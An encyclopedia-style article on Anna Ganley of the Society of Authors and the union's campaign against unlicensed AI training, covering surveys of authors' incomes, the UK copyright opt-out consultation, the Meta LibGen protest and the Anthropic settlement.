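# Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, and the union's campaign over generative AI

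## Anna Ganley's career and the work of the Society of Authors

Anna Ganley is the chief executive of the Society of Authors (SoA), the UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators. The union dates from 1884 and, according to its website, has 12,500 members. Ganley has worked there since 2005 and took over from Nicola Solomon in April 2024.

Much of Ganley's job has nothing to do with technology. She matters to AI policy because companies such as OpenAI and Meta train language models on enormous quantities of prose, much of it still in copyright, and authors have a legal say over who copies their books. Few novelists or translators have the time to answer a government consultation on the subject, so their union does it for them. The job also gives Ganley a public platform. She asked the government for tighter rules to protect authors' copyright against AI in *Great exploitations*,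 a 2026 article for the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party.

### From maternity cover to chief executive

The Bookseller, the trade paper of British publishing, reported Ganley's appointment as chief executive in January 2024. According to its report, she joined the SoA in 2005 as maternity cover and went on to be office manager, events manager, website manager and head of staff, before becoming chief operating officer in 2022. Published profiles mention no job before 2005. The Companies House register dates the handover to 19 April 2024, when Solomon stepped down as company secretary and Ganley took the post.

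Ganley's career has been in running an organisation and looking after its members. She told The Bookseller about setting up the Carers' Network, the union's first online peer support group, and coordinating the ADCI Network for authors living with disabilities and chronic illnesses. She also represented the SoA on Creative UK's Diversity Leaders' Forum and Camden Council's Inclusive Business Network. Her goals as chief executive were to work well with a new chair, help elect a new president, prepare the strategy to follow the five-year plan ending in 2025, and start more projects for members who felt overlooked.

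The remarks the paper printed did not mention AI. In March 2025 Ganley gave the interview that New Writing South published as *AI is the biggest threat to writers, and the livelihoods of writers* (2025). A few lines in the trade press are thin evidence of her earlier priorities, though, and the SoA was surveying authors about generative AI in the same month as the announcement.

Ganley holds three outside posts related to copyright and the book trade. A speaker biography from New Writing South, a writers' organisation, lists her as chair of the Creators' Rights Alliance (CRA), a board member of the International Authors' Forum and a member of the London Book Fair's advisory board. The biography gives no start dates. The London Book Fair's *Advisory Board* page still lists her ahead of the March 2027 fair, alongside the heads of the publishers' and booksellers' associations. When Solomon announced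 her retirement, Anderson noted in *In England* that Solomon had also chaired the CRA and sat on the board of the International Authors' Forum, so those two seats probably have more to do with the chief executive's job than with Ganley herself.

The Creators' Rights Alliance (CRA) is the most useful of the three for lobbying. This coalition of unions, trade associations and other groups led by creators campaigns on contracts, pay, working conditions and intellectual property. It puts the combined membership of these bodies at over 500,000, from photographers and musicians to journalists, though this presumably counts some people more than once. In 2023 the alliance joined the Creative Industries Council, a forum where the industries meet ministers, co-chaired by the culture secretary. Like the SoA, the alliance holds that developers may not train AI models on creators' work unless the creators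 have specifically agreed a licence. It also accepts that AI programs can be useful tools.

Solomon, by contrast, was a solicitor with more than 30 years' experience in intellectual property and media law. According to the British Copyright Council's *New General Secretary for the Society of Authors*, she had been the Society's legal adviser for two decades before she succeeded Mark Le Fanu in March 2011. Membership rose from under 9,000 to 12,400 during her tenure and has barely changed since. In October 2023, The Bookseller listed her causes as fees for authors who appear at festivals, the extension of library-loan payments to e-books, a scheme to pay royalties on used books, and a campaign for fair contract terms.

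Published accounts of Ganley's career list no legal post. When she became chief executive, she had worked alongside Solomon for 12 years and had long known the members. She still quarrelled with them in October 2026, when the SoA withdrew from its own charter on AI use after they objected.

### What the union does, and who decides

Under its *Articles of Association* (2014), the Society of Authors exists to protect the rights and further the interests of authors of every kind of work, including literary, scientific, technical and musical work. For most members this means advice. Members with an offer from a publisher can have staff vet the contract clause by clause, in confidence and at no extra charge. The union also trains writers in negotiation and tax, and supports volunteer-run groups for particular genres, regions and circumstances.

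The SoA also gives money to authors. In 2023 its Authors' Contingency Fund was awarding more than £300,000 a year to those in financial difficulty, and its 2024 awards gave out over £140,000 in prizes. Part of the union's own income comes from managing literary estates. Anderson counted 58, including those of George Bernard Shaw, Virginia Woolf and T. S. Eliot. The SoA sells permissions to print, translate and stage these writers' works, and the Women's Prize's *What the Society of Authors can do to support you* says the proceeds sustain the union's advocacy. The union therefore has a financial interest in licensing, which it also urges on AI companies.

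The management committee, which is the SoA's board of directors, sets policy. Under the 2014 articles it has between eight and fourteen members, who serve three-year terms and must take at least a year off after a second term. The committee appoints the chief executive, who may not sit on it, and sets her pay and terms. According to the poet Matt Abbott, a candidate in 2025, three places come up each year, and the union holds a ballot if more than three people stand. The Bookseller's *Fox O’Loughlin elected new SoA chair succeeding Harris* (2024) describes twelve elected members who meet six times a year and set strategy with the chairs of groups such as the Translators Association. The SoA publishes the committee's minutes. The novelist Joanne Harris, who chaired the committee for four years, told members in a farewell post that no single person determines policy, including the chair. Ganley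 runs the staff, negotiates strategy with the committee and speaks for the union in public, but she cannot settle its position on AI alone.

On paper, a majority of voting members can also overrule the SoA's committee. The SoA is a company with 72 shares, which nominees hold on trust, and the nominees may act only as the full members decide. By a simple majority, the shareholders can direct the committee to do something or refrain from it, but they cannot undo what it has already done. In 2022 critics among the members forced a vote on whether Harris should stand down as chair, which she won easily. A linked call for a review of how the SoA protects free speech lost by 593 votes to 161.

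The Society of Authors (SoA) held an extraordinary general meeting on 2 May 2024, less than two weeks after Ganley became company secretary. Fossil Free Books, a coalition of book trade workers, had organised two of the three resolutions. One called on financial institutions tied to the book industry to give up their fossil fuel investments. The other, drawn up with Book Workers for a Free Palestine, asked the SoA to issue a statement calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza and condemning the targeting of writers and journalists there. The committee backed the first and urged members to reject the second, arguing that general political questions lay outside its remit. Fossil Free Books' *A clear double standard on Palestine* (2024) reports that the divestment resolution passed by 1,480 votes to 251 and the Gaza resolution failed by 883 to 786.

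The proposers pointed out that the SoA had declared solidarity with Ukrainian writers three days after Russia's invasion, and that the committee was relying on a policy it had updated only that January. Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin, who had succeeded Harris as chair, replied in The Bookseller that members had voted on whether to publish a statement, and that nobody should take the result as a verdict on a ceasefire. She said the board would now discuss how to act on the divestment vote. Even when members pass a resolution by a landslide, the committee and staff still have to decide what it means in practice.

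### Training, copyright and permission

The third resolution that day concerned AI. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns in a large collection of existing work. To make a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developers copy books, articles and web pages into a dataset and cut the text into short fragments. The model starts as a huge set of numbers with no useful values. In a process called training, it predicts each fragment from the ones before it, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After training on trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any passage fluently.

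Whoever holds the copyright in a book decides who may copy it. Permission to copy is called a licence, and it usually has to be paid for. Authors can grant licences themselves or through a collecting society, which gathers fees on behalf of many writers. The main one for British writers, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), argues that a market in licences for AI is already developing but cannot work unless developers disclose which works they have used.

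A copyright exception is a statutory rule that lets people copy work without asking permission. UK law has a narrow exception for computer analysis in non-commercial research, and the dispute over AI is about a much broader one that would cover commercial training. With an opt-out, the exception applies unless the rightsholder objects, so authors have to refuse permission instead of companies having to ask for it. In a news report that the copyright blogger Kip Currier reposted, the novelist Philippa Gregory compared this to putting a sign on the front door asking burglars to pass by. Her comparison assumes that training without permission is theft, which is the point in dispute.

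The SoA regards the law as already clear. In 2024 it wrote to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Apple and Meta. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors writes to AI firms demanding appropriate remuneration and consent* reports its argument that developers infringe copyright when they use a work without a licence, and that there is a further infringement whenever a model's output reproduces the whole or a substantial part of it. AI companies contest the first claim. If the union is right, a broad copyright exception would legalise something that is now unlawful and remove a claim to payment that authors already have, whereas authors would lose much less if the companies are right.

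### The AI work Ganley took over

The union's campaign over generative AI began before the change of chief executive. In *CEO Blog*, Ganley (2026) dates it to 2022, the year she became chief operating officer. The government first proposed a broad copyright exception that same year, and the SoA and the CRA opposed it from the start, according to againstthebox in *The Society of Authors survey*. The proposal never became law.

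In June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the union published guidance on how authors could protect themselves and their work. WritersServices (2023), an advice site for writers, reported this along with the SoA's warning that AI systems were "already having a direct impact on SoA members". When Solomon announced her retirement that October, she put AI among the trade's most pressing problems. Authors including Sathnam Sanghera and Damian Barr had just told The Bookseller of their distress at finding their books in AI training systems. Solomon wanted creators to be able to control how platforms used their work and to earn something from it, and she wanted protection against fakes. Control and payment were still the union's main demands three years later.

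Ganley therefore inherited a settled position, a body of advice and, in the CRA, an alliance with access to ministers. In May 2024 the members added their formal backing by passing a resolution that opposed the use of their work to train AI models. McInnes reported in *SOA Takes Stand* that it received 97% of the vote. Only 1,929 members, under a sixth of the total, took part in the meeting's votes, so the figure shows what active members thought but not what the rest did. Still, the voters were nearly unanimous on AI, though they had split almost evenly over Gaza the same day.

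## Ganley's case against unlicensed generative AI, and the evidence for it

Ganley has made her argument most fully in an interview with New Writing South in March 2025, in the Fabian Society article, and in *AI: Collaborator, Competitor or Cannibal?*, an essay for the website The Writing Platform. In all three she argues, in much the same way, that language models depend on authors' work, that developers copied that work without permission or payment, and that the models now produce text that competes with it. She concludes that developers should get authors' consent, pay them, disclose what they copied, and label what their models produce.

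### The argument, step by step

Ganley spends the least time on the claim that models depend on authors, writing in the Fabian article that without original content they "have nothing to be trained on". Nobody disputes this of writing in general. It is harder to say how much a model owes to books, and any single novel is a tiny part of training data that contains trillions of fragments of text. But the companies plainly wanted books. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) report in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* that the American case Bartz v. Anthropic revealed how Anthropic had obtained them. It had acquired at least five million books from LibGen, an online library of pirated texts, and two million from a similar site. It also cut millions of printed books from their bindings to scan them.

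Ganley's main example of copying is Meta, which allegedly used 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers from LibGen to train its Llama model. The SoA and the CRA wrote to more than 70 technology companies asking them to train their systems ethically. The few that answered said they needed no licence because of fair use, a defence in American copyright law. Ganley replies that fair use and its British counterpart, fair dealing, cover only "a handful of specific, non-commercial cases".

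That is roughly right for Britain but too narrow for the United States, where a commercial company can rely on the defence and judges weigh several factors, including the effect on the market for the original work. In Kadrey v. Meta, another American case about training on books, Judge Chhabria thought that a flood of competing books could decide the outcome, but the writers who sued had not produced evidence of one. Ganley's claim about competition is therefore relevant in court as well as in politics.

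Ganley describes AI as a "triple blow": pirates put authors' books online, companies train models on them, and the models then produce work "in the style of" the originals. The third complaint is legally much weaker than the others because copyright protects an author's words but not style as such. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* that competition without copying is not infringement. Authors therefore have to base their claim on the earlier copying.

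This leaves a gap in the argument, because a model trained only on licensed books would compete with authors just as hard. Licensing would help by paying authors something for the damage and letting some of them refuse, but it would not bring back a translator's lost commissions. Ganley does not address this in any of the three pieces.

Ganley wants government to make developers disclose exactly which materials they trained on, keep records that outsiders can audit, and explain how their systems make decisions. She also wants clear labels on AI output and consistent rules across countries. Disclosure comes first because authors can hardly sue a company if they don't know whether it used their books. Publishers Weekly reports that 77% of the more than 13,000 authors surveyed by ALCS, the collecting society, did not know. Ganley also objects to leaving enforcement to individual writers, who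 would have to pay for a long case against a company with far better lawyers.

Ganley tells Fabian readers that UK copyright law needs no changes, which appears to conflict with the essay's call for existing regulation to be "respected and strengthened". She seems to mean that the new duties should apply to disclosure and leave authors' rights as they are, which would make the two positions compatible.

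### What Ganley accepts about AI

"We are not against AI", Ganley told New Writing South in 2025, adding that many members used it for creative prompts or to speed up their work. In the essay she calls it a "virtual collaborator" and praises Hannah Silva's *My Child, the Algorithm*, which weaves memoir and fiction through conversations with a toddler and an early language model. She expects AI to improve people's lives in many ways, but doubts that it will ever take over creative work entirely, because people will still want to connect with other people.

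The ALCS survey suggests that many authors would accept training on the right terms. They were not necessarily opposed if developers asked permission (91%), paid fairly (96%) and gave credit (87%), and about 81% would welcome a collective licence.

On 15 October 2026, however, Ganley told members that there could "never be any truly ethical use of generative AI", while insisting that the union's position had not changed. She was apologising to members who objected to the charter, whereas she had written the essay for a publicly funded project on creative technology, and this difference in audience explains much of the contrast. She is unlikely to have changed her mind since the day before, when she said in the press release *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026) that the charter went a little way towards working out how AI could be used ethically and responsibly.

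Her reasons had changed, though. Besides unlicensed training, she now cited harm to the environment and to disempowered communities, which she had not mentioned in the three earlier pieces. Licensing would not prevent either harm. A developer who paid for every book would have met her main objection in 2025, but by her reasoning of October 2026 its product would still be unethical. "Brave New World?", a report the SoA published with four other bodies in January 2026, had already made the environmental complaint. So her view probably did harden, but over months rather than in a day, and the row with members made it public.

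### Surveys of lost income

Much of the evidence that AI is costing authors money comes from surveys of authors. The SoA ran its first large survey on the subject in January 2024, when the models were far weaker than today's. It approached its members and other authors and received 787 responses, so under 7% of members responded. According to the union's press release, reposted by Theatre Full Stop as *SoA survey reveals a third of translators...*, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, while 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators said it had reduced the value of their income. Among fiction writers, 65% expected it to hurt their future earnings.

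In the same survey, 22% of respondents had used generative AI in their work. Translators had done so most often, at 37%, and 8% of translators said a publisher or client had asked them to. Ganley calls literary translators the "canaries in the coalmine" because publishers now ask them to correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch.

Authors who have lost work to AI have more reason than others to fill in a questionnaire about it, so 36% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all British translators affected. Respondents also had to judge for themselves why they had lost work, and clients who stop commissioning seldom explain why. The survey does show that some people were reporting real losses by early 2024, and in which trades. The gap between translators and illustrators is probably more reliable than either figure, because the same bias should affect both groups.

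Clementine Collett's study for the University of Cambridge is more careful about who took part. Between February and May 2025 she surveyed 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing, and also ran interviews and focus groups. *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports that 39% of the novelists say generative AI has already reduced their income and 85% expect it to do so in future. Ganley is more hopeful than the 51% who think AI is likely to replace their work entirely. The survey still covers only people who agreed to talk about AI, and the novelists' forecasts are evidence of how worried they are rather than of what will happen.

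They give several causes. Collett (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, mentions competition from AI-generated books, as well as imitations that appear online under real authors' names. Novelists also told her that the copywriting and translation work they live on between books was dwindling. Only the competition from AI-generated books is quite what Ganley means by cannibalising. Selling a fake under someone else's name is fraud, whether or not the model used to make it was licensed, and a company that uses ChatGPT for its brochures isn't replacing a novel.

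Most of Collett's respondents saw benefits in AI but objected to it writing whole novels, which is close to the position Ganley took in 2025. Of everyone Collett surveyed, 80% agreed that AI benefits parts of society. Among the novelists, 67% never used it and the rest used it mostly to look things up, but 97% were "extremely negative" about AI producing whole novels.

"Brave New World?", published by the SoA and bodies for illustrators, musicians, photographers and performers, has the most alarming figures and the least clear basis. Publishers Weekly reports that 86% of the authors surveyed said AI had reduced their earnings, 72% that it had cut their job opportunities and 57% that their career was no longer sustainable. According to the Association of Photographers' press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), the report draws on recent surveys and published information from the five organisations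 rather than one new survey. The organisations have over 80,000 members, but the law firm Wiggin, in *AI and Copyright*, puts the number surveyed at about 10,000 across all the professions. Neither press account gives the number of authors surveyed.

Some of the data was also two years old. The report's figures for lower earnings and lost commissions among translators and illustrators are identical to those of January 2024. As a result, authors at large appear twice as likely as translators to have lost income, which is odd because Ganley describes translators as the first to suffer. The most likely explanation is that the 86% comes from a later survey with a different question. Ganley's essay mentions a survey from January 2025 but doesn't give the number of replies.

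The 86% is also more than double the 39% in Collett's study, which was done at about the same time if that date is right. Part of the gap may be because the SoA's members include illustrators and translators as well as novelists. Wording may explain more of it, since Ganley says in the Fabian article that 86% told the union AI had "affected" their earnings, which is weaker than "reduced". Collett's figure is safer to quote, at least for novelists.

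Ganley is sometimes loose with such numbers. She writes that 93% "of our members" call generative AI an existential threat, when she can only mean those who answered. She says over a third of the SoA's illustrators have lost commissions, but in "Brave New World?" 26% had lost commissions and over a third reported lower earnings. She may have had a newer survey in mind. She also cites a 60% fall in authors' earnings over 16 years. That figure comes from ALCS research published in 2022, too early for AI to have had much effect, as she acknowledges in the essay but not in the Fabian article. The photographers' press release contains a worse error, a 142% fall in income, which is impossible. It probably means that losses grew by that much.

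The unions are open about why they collect these figures. Isabelle Doran, who heads the photographers' association and is a vice-chair of the CRA, explained the report's purpose to a meeting of journalists, according to The Freelance's *This is for the future of humanity*. The government was preparing an assessment of how its copyright plans would affect the economy, and the unions feared it would look only at the opportunities, so they wanted to present evidence of harm first. That is reasonable for a union, but it is also a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on members' answers.

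### Whether AI books compete with human ones

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether AI output is good enough to compete with human writing. They asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes, and three AI models, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Readers chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. When the models were given only instructions and examples, 28 readers with the same training as the writers strongly preferred the human passages. A group of 516 college-educated readers thought the AI passages were better written.

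The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on one author's complete works at a time. Both groups now preferred the AI. The trained readers chose its passages for quality about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. The median cost was $81 per author.

This strongly supports Ganley's third step, because the author's own books made the imitation good. It also answers part of the objection about licensing, since an author who could refuse permission could at least stop a developer from doing this lawfully. But 450 words is far shorter than a novel. The human writers were also imitating, and nobody compared the AI's imitation of Margaret Atwood with Atwood's own writing. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

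The best source on actual sales is the 2026 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. They ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, through an AI detector and matched the results to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the sample but only 11.3% of revenue. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing to about 20% by mid-2026.

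Books with no detected AI text also earned less, which matters more for Ganley's case. Their average revenue around launch fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of the eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and least. The researchers also stress that the number of books on sale grew much faster than revenue. This is weaker evidence, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and so starts almost empty. The launch comparison avoids this problem, but it is still observational, and genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

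The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) reached a more cheerful conclusion from a larger sample in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, which studied over 330,000 of the ten million e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases nearly tripled from 2022, and by 2025 more than half of new books contained AI text. Most of these found few readers. Yet authors who had been publishing before language models arrived released more books afterwards, and the economists estimate that AI books raised the benefit to readers by about 7% in 2025.

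The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Reimers and Waldfogel examine whether established authors stop publishing, while Chakrabarty and colleagues examine what each book earns. Authors can keep publishing while earning less from each book, which is roughly what Ganley fears. Neither study covers translators or illustrators, and both are about e-books on Amazon, while 90% of the novelists in Collett's survey have traditional publishers. For these novelists, the damage to book sales is still mostly a prediction.

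### Dangers beyond the arts

Ganley worries about more than money. Her essay ends with the concern that people who lose human creativity may also lose empathy and critical thinking. In October 2026 she went further, calling generative AI "not only a danger to human creativity but also to broader society" in Davis's press release for the charter. She conceded that the charter would not solve the large-scale threats generative AI poses, but did not say what they were. She may have meant the risks to humanity that people inside AI companies had recently warned about, since the release refers to those warnings. Her published arguments, however, are about authors and their work, so they offer little evidence for or against a wider catastrophe.

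In the same statement, Ganley urged the new government to use the UK's presidency of the G20 to show leadership on AI. She wanted it to be willing to regulate to protect citizens' safety and security, and to enforce copyright law. The appeal to safety was new, but she had already argued in the Fabian article that a global technology needs consistent rules across borders. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

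## The campaign over copyright and AI training

For most of Ganley's time as chief executive, the campaign opposed a government proposal to let AI companies copy protected works for training unless the rightsholder objected. The government made the proposal on 17 December 2024 and gave the public ten weeks to respond. It withdrew its support fifteen months after making the proposal, but did not replace it.

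### The exception the government wanted

Some AI developers already rely on exceptions in UK copyright law, including one from 2014 for non-commercial research and one for temporary copies, such as those a web browser stores while showing a page. The temporary-copy exception applies only if the copies are short-lived and have no economic value of their own, so it is hard to apply to a library of books on a company's servers.

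Where AI firms train their models is a bigger problem for authors. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, and the large AI firms told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. A British novelist with a strong right under UK law can therefore have nobody to enforce it against.

The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, allow data mining for any purpose without permission, or allow it with an opt-out. Ministers preferred the opt-out. Under it, companies could train commercial models on anything they had lawful access to, whether free online or through a subscription, unless the rightsholder had reserved the work in a form that software could read. Developers would also have to be more open about what they used. Ministers promised not to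 introduce this exception to copyright without rules on disclosure and workable tools for opting out.

Ministers argued that the existing law helped neither side. Leading developers trained elsewhere and owed British authors nothing under British law, while small British firms that couldn't afford to go abroad faced the legal risk. They feared that a strict licensing rule would keep the best models out of the UK without producing many more licences. With an opt-out, a publisher could withhold its valuable work and sell access to it, and developers could use the rest. The EU already had a similar rule.

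Google supported a modified version. OpenAI and Anthropic preferred a broad exception with no opt-out, and OpenAI said companies needed that legal certainty before investing billions in Britain. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, argued that developers would train on British work regardless of British law, so the country might as well have the economic benefit.

This is a serious argument, but it also weakens the case for an exception. If a company can already train in California, a new British rule gives it little reason to move. Officials came round to a similar view in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concluded that an opt-out exception might not be decisive for many firms, because energy costs, computing power and American court rulings would also matter.

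### Why books are hard to opt out

The most common way to refuse AI companies is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. It works reasonably well for newspapers, which publish on their own sites, but novelists don't control the retailers' preview pages, e-book files and pirate sites where their text appears. A label inside the e-book file doesn't solve this, because it is lost when somebody scans the paperback or copies out the text. Anthropic cut up and scanned millions of printed books, so there was no file in which an author could have recorded an objection.

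Ministers had admitted much of this in the consultation, acknowledging that a reservation on one copy would not cover unmarked copies of the same work, and that robots.txt could not block individual works, or block generative AI while allowing search engines. They suggested that developers might have to avoid every copy of a work once its owner had reserved their rights.

The SoA had already tried its own opt-out. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) interpreted the letters that the SoA and the CRA sent to AI companies that year as reserving rights against data mining. The letters probably would not have counted for online works under the government's scheme, because they were not machine-readable.

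Authors also objected to the timing. Abie Longstaff, who chairs the SoA's group for children's writers and illustrators, argued in The Independent that opting out would be "meaningless" because nobody can remove a book from a model that has already learned from it. Longstaff, in *Why I*, slightly overstates this, since a developer could still leave the book out of its next model. But a writer who hears about the rule a year late can no longer keep the book out of the current model. The CRA told the government that opting out would be "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for those with very many works.

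Supporters of the opt-out reasonably replied that more than half of news publishers already blocked the main AI crawlers, and that developers generally respected these blocks. The exception would not cover pirated copies, because nobody has lawful access to them. Registries such as Spawning's "Do Not Train" list could cover other copies. A creator lists a work there once, and developers can exclude it from a dataset wherever the copy came from.

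A registry would suit books much better, because it applies to the work wherever the text turns up. But many AI developers opposed opt-outs of this kind and wanted signals at the place where they collected the data. OpenAI complained that it would need a fresh legal review at every training run to check for newly reserved works. Authors had a strong case against the 2024 proposal because the opt-out that developers found practical would have protected novels badly, though this doesn't prove that no opt-out could work.

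Several developers opposed the proposal for the opposite reason. They expected opting out to be so easy that the exception would leave them little to train on. Officials admitted in 2026 that they could not tell how many works would remain available.

The government received 11,520 responses. By its final count, 81% preferred licensing in all cases, 10% preferred no change and 3% supported the opt-out. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that more than 3,000 responses used template letters, so the figures reflect how well the creative industries organised rather than public opinion. The ALCS survey, in which most authors were open to licensed training, is a better guide to authors' views.

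### The Meta protest and a defeat in Parliament

On 20 March 2025 The Atlantic reported that Meta had used the pirate library LibGen to develop its models. Authors began posting pictures of their titles in the collection. On 1 April the Society of Authors called a protest at Meta's London office for 3 April (*SoA day of action following allegations of Meta's mass theft*, 2025).

Locus' *AI News* (2025) quotes a filing from the American lawsuit against Meta. The plaintiffs claimed in it that Meta's decision-makers, including Mark Zuckerberg, knew that LibGen was pirated. Longstaff wrote that Meta had considered licences and decided they would be too slow and expensive. More than 12,000 authors had signed a petition asking Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, to hold the company to account. Dawn (2025) describes the author Sophie Parkin protesting with a sign on her sunhat that read "AI pay authors".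 Ganley published a diary of the day on the SoA's website on 9 April.

Meta's use of LibGen was a weak argument against the opt-out, because Meta was relying on American fair use and the British proposal would have excluded pirated copies anyway. It was a much better argument for disclosure, because authors had learned about the copying from a lawsuit and a magazine.

That spring, the campaigners fought for AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Members of the House of Lords, notably Baroness Kidron, proposed this through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was then going through Parliament. The SoA reported on its own part in the campaign in a post of 8 May, "A month of lobbying government on AI". On 14 May ministers blocked a Lords amendment by invoking financial privilege, which lets the Commons overrule the Lords on proposals that cost public money. In The Bookseller,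 Ganley criticised the "injustice" of the government's position.

The Act passed on 19 June without the disclosure duty campaigners had sought. But Wilkins (2026) explains in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that it required the government to report on copyright and AI within nine months. Ministers also had to publish an economic impact assessment. The government has since acknowledged that these commitments came out of the parliamentary debate.

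Ganley made her case to the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee on 4 November 2025. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), she compared creators to Robin Hood's merry men and technology companies to the people who had robbed them. She also complained that ministers had published their AI Opportunities Action Plan before the consultation closed, as if they had already made up their minds.

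Ganley's best evidence was the licensing deals that, she said, technology companies had made with publishers for material they couldn't take from the internet. She said HarperCollins had arranged one that required each author's consent. If companies pay when they can't copy for free, a law that lets them copy more for free will probably reduce what they pay. Licensing also has limits, since by Ganley's account an author gets a single fee for permanent use.

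Lord Knight put the technology industry's argument to the witnesses. An investor had told him that people also read, take inspiration and write, and owe money only if they plagiarise. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association answered that human readers have lawful access to what they read, even in a library, where authors receive a small payment for each loan. His answer addresses training on pirated books from LibGen, but it doesn't explain why a company that buys a novel should need a further licence to train on it.

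### What the government dropped in March 2026

At the London Book Fair in March 2026, the week before the government was due to report, visitors received copies of *Don't Steal This Book*. It listed about 10,000 writers, including Kazuo Ishiguro, Malorie Blackman and Richard Osman, and was otherwise blank. The back cover carried a message telling the government not to "legalise book theft to benefit AI companies". The SoA publicised the book on 10 March and launched its Human Authored label the next day.

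The government published its report on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed. It said a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and it decided not to pursue the version without an opt-out "at this time". In a statement quoted by the International Publishers Association, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that people should be paid fairly for their work.

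The SoA headlined its post "A 'hard-won moment' as the government scraps copyright exception for AI training". "Scraps" is too strong, because the exception had never been in force and the government had stopped preferring it without ruling it out. The law firm Osborne Clarke advised clients in *Opted out* (2026) that "all options remain on the table". In PetaPixel's *UK Creatives Score Victory Against AI Companies in Training Dispute* (2026), the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex warned that ministers were still considering weakening copyright to benefit AI companies. The headline was more accurate about the politics than the law, since a minister would find it hard to revive a plan that only 3% of respondents supported.

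Ganley was more careful, calling it "a hard-won moment for authors and creators" but telling Publishers Weekly that every further day of uncertainty put authors' incomes at risk.

The main remaining threat is a narrower exception for science and research, or for public purposes such as finding harmful content online. Critics fear that developers could train under a research exception first and negotiate licences later, from a stronger position. The government's outline would prevent much of this, as it suggests that such an exception need not cover general-purpose models or systems whose output competes with the original works. But it is only an outline, and how well it protects authors would depend on the drafting.

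The government put off a decision on most other questions. It agreed that disclosure helps authors assert their rights, and offered to develop best practice with industry. It would not intervene in the licensing market for the moment, nor change the law on models trained abroad. Meredith had compared such models to products made overseas from goods stolen in Britain, then sold back to the British. The government worried that companies would withdraw their models from the UK, where many small firms build on them.

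The existing law therefore stayed in place, although ministers had said in 2024 that it "cannot continue" and only a tenth of respondents had chosen it. Ganley had wanted to keep existing copyright law and add compulsory disclosure, but disclosure was not made compulsory.

Little had changed by the autumn. On 27 August the government answered Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which had passed 10,000 signatures. The petition had asked for a legal duty of disclosure, but the government promised to look at best practice as part of a wider review. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask which department was now in charge of AI and copyright. She also asked when he would launch the consultation the government had planned for the summer on digital replicas, which are AI copies of people's faces and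 voices.

### How much credit Ganley and the SoA deserve

The SoA's allies were generous with credit. In *AI versus authors* (2026), the European Writers' Council congratulated the union, one of its members, on "successfully defending copyright". Beside the text was a photograph of Ganley outside the technology ministry with representatives of photographers, illustrators, musicians and crime writers. Pan Macmillan credited the Publishers Association's taskforce and the Creative Rights in AI Coalition alongside the SoA. In Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026), the Writers' Guild of Great Britain welcomed the report as "a win for collective action".

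Elton John and Paul McCartney attracted far more attention than any union official could, and the fight over disclosure took place in the Lords. The government also gave reasons that had little to do with authors, including thin evidence of economic benefit and unsettled law abroad. Many technology companies didn't much like the proposal either.

There is better evidence that arguments from the SoA, which Ganley leads, and the CRA, which she chairs, reached the people writing the policy. In the 2026 report, officials quoted the SoA's complaint that the consultation was creating uncertainty and harming the market for licences. They also used the CRA's response to explain why opting out would burden individuals. Ganley shared this work with others. Isabelle Doran, the CRA's vice-chair, told London Freelance Branch about meetings such as a drop-in for Labour MPs, for which the backbencher Lee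 Barron helped to find a room. Without Ganley, the government would probably still have retreated, but its report might have contained less about individual authors.

### Payment for past copying

Even defeating the exception outright would have left authors unpaid for books that companies had already copied. In its 2024 letters, the CRA demanded payment for past as well as future use, and Ganley told the Lords committee that members wanted compensation. So far the only large sum has come from the United States.

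Bartz v. Anthropic initially concerned both training and piracy. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but allowed the claims over pirated copies to proceed, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle them. The settlement received final approval on 20 July 2026, according to its official website. Payment depends on whether a book is on the settlement's list, not where its author lives, so British writers could also claim.

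Claimants received notices in early September. Davis (2026), in *Anthropic settlement notices*, answered SoA members' most common questions about them on 16 September. An author and a publisher may both own rights in a book and have to agree on how to divide the money. If they disagreed, they had 60 days to send in supporting information, twice the original limit. The Authors Guild, the SoA's American counterpart, was still trying to clear up "a great deal of confusion" in *Anthropic Settlement Payments* (2026), two days before a deadline on 20 November.

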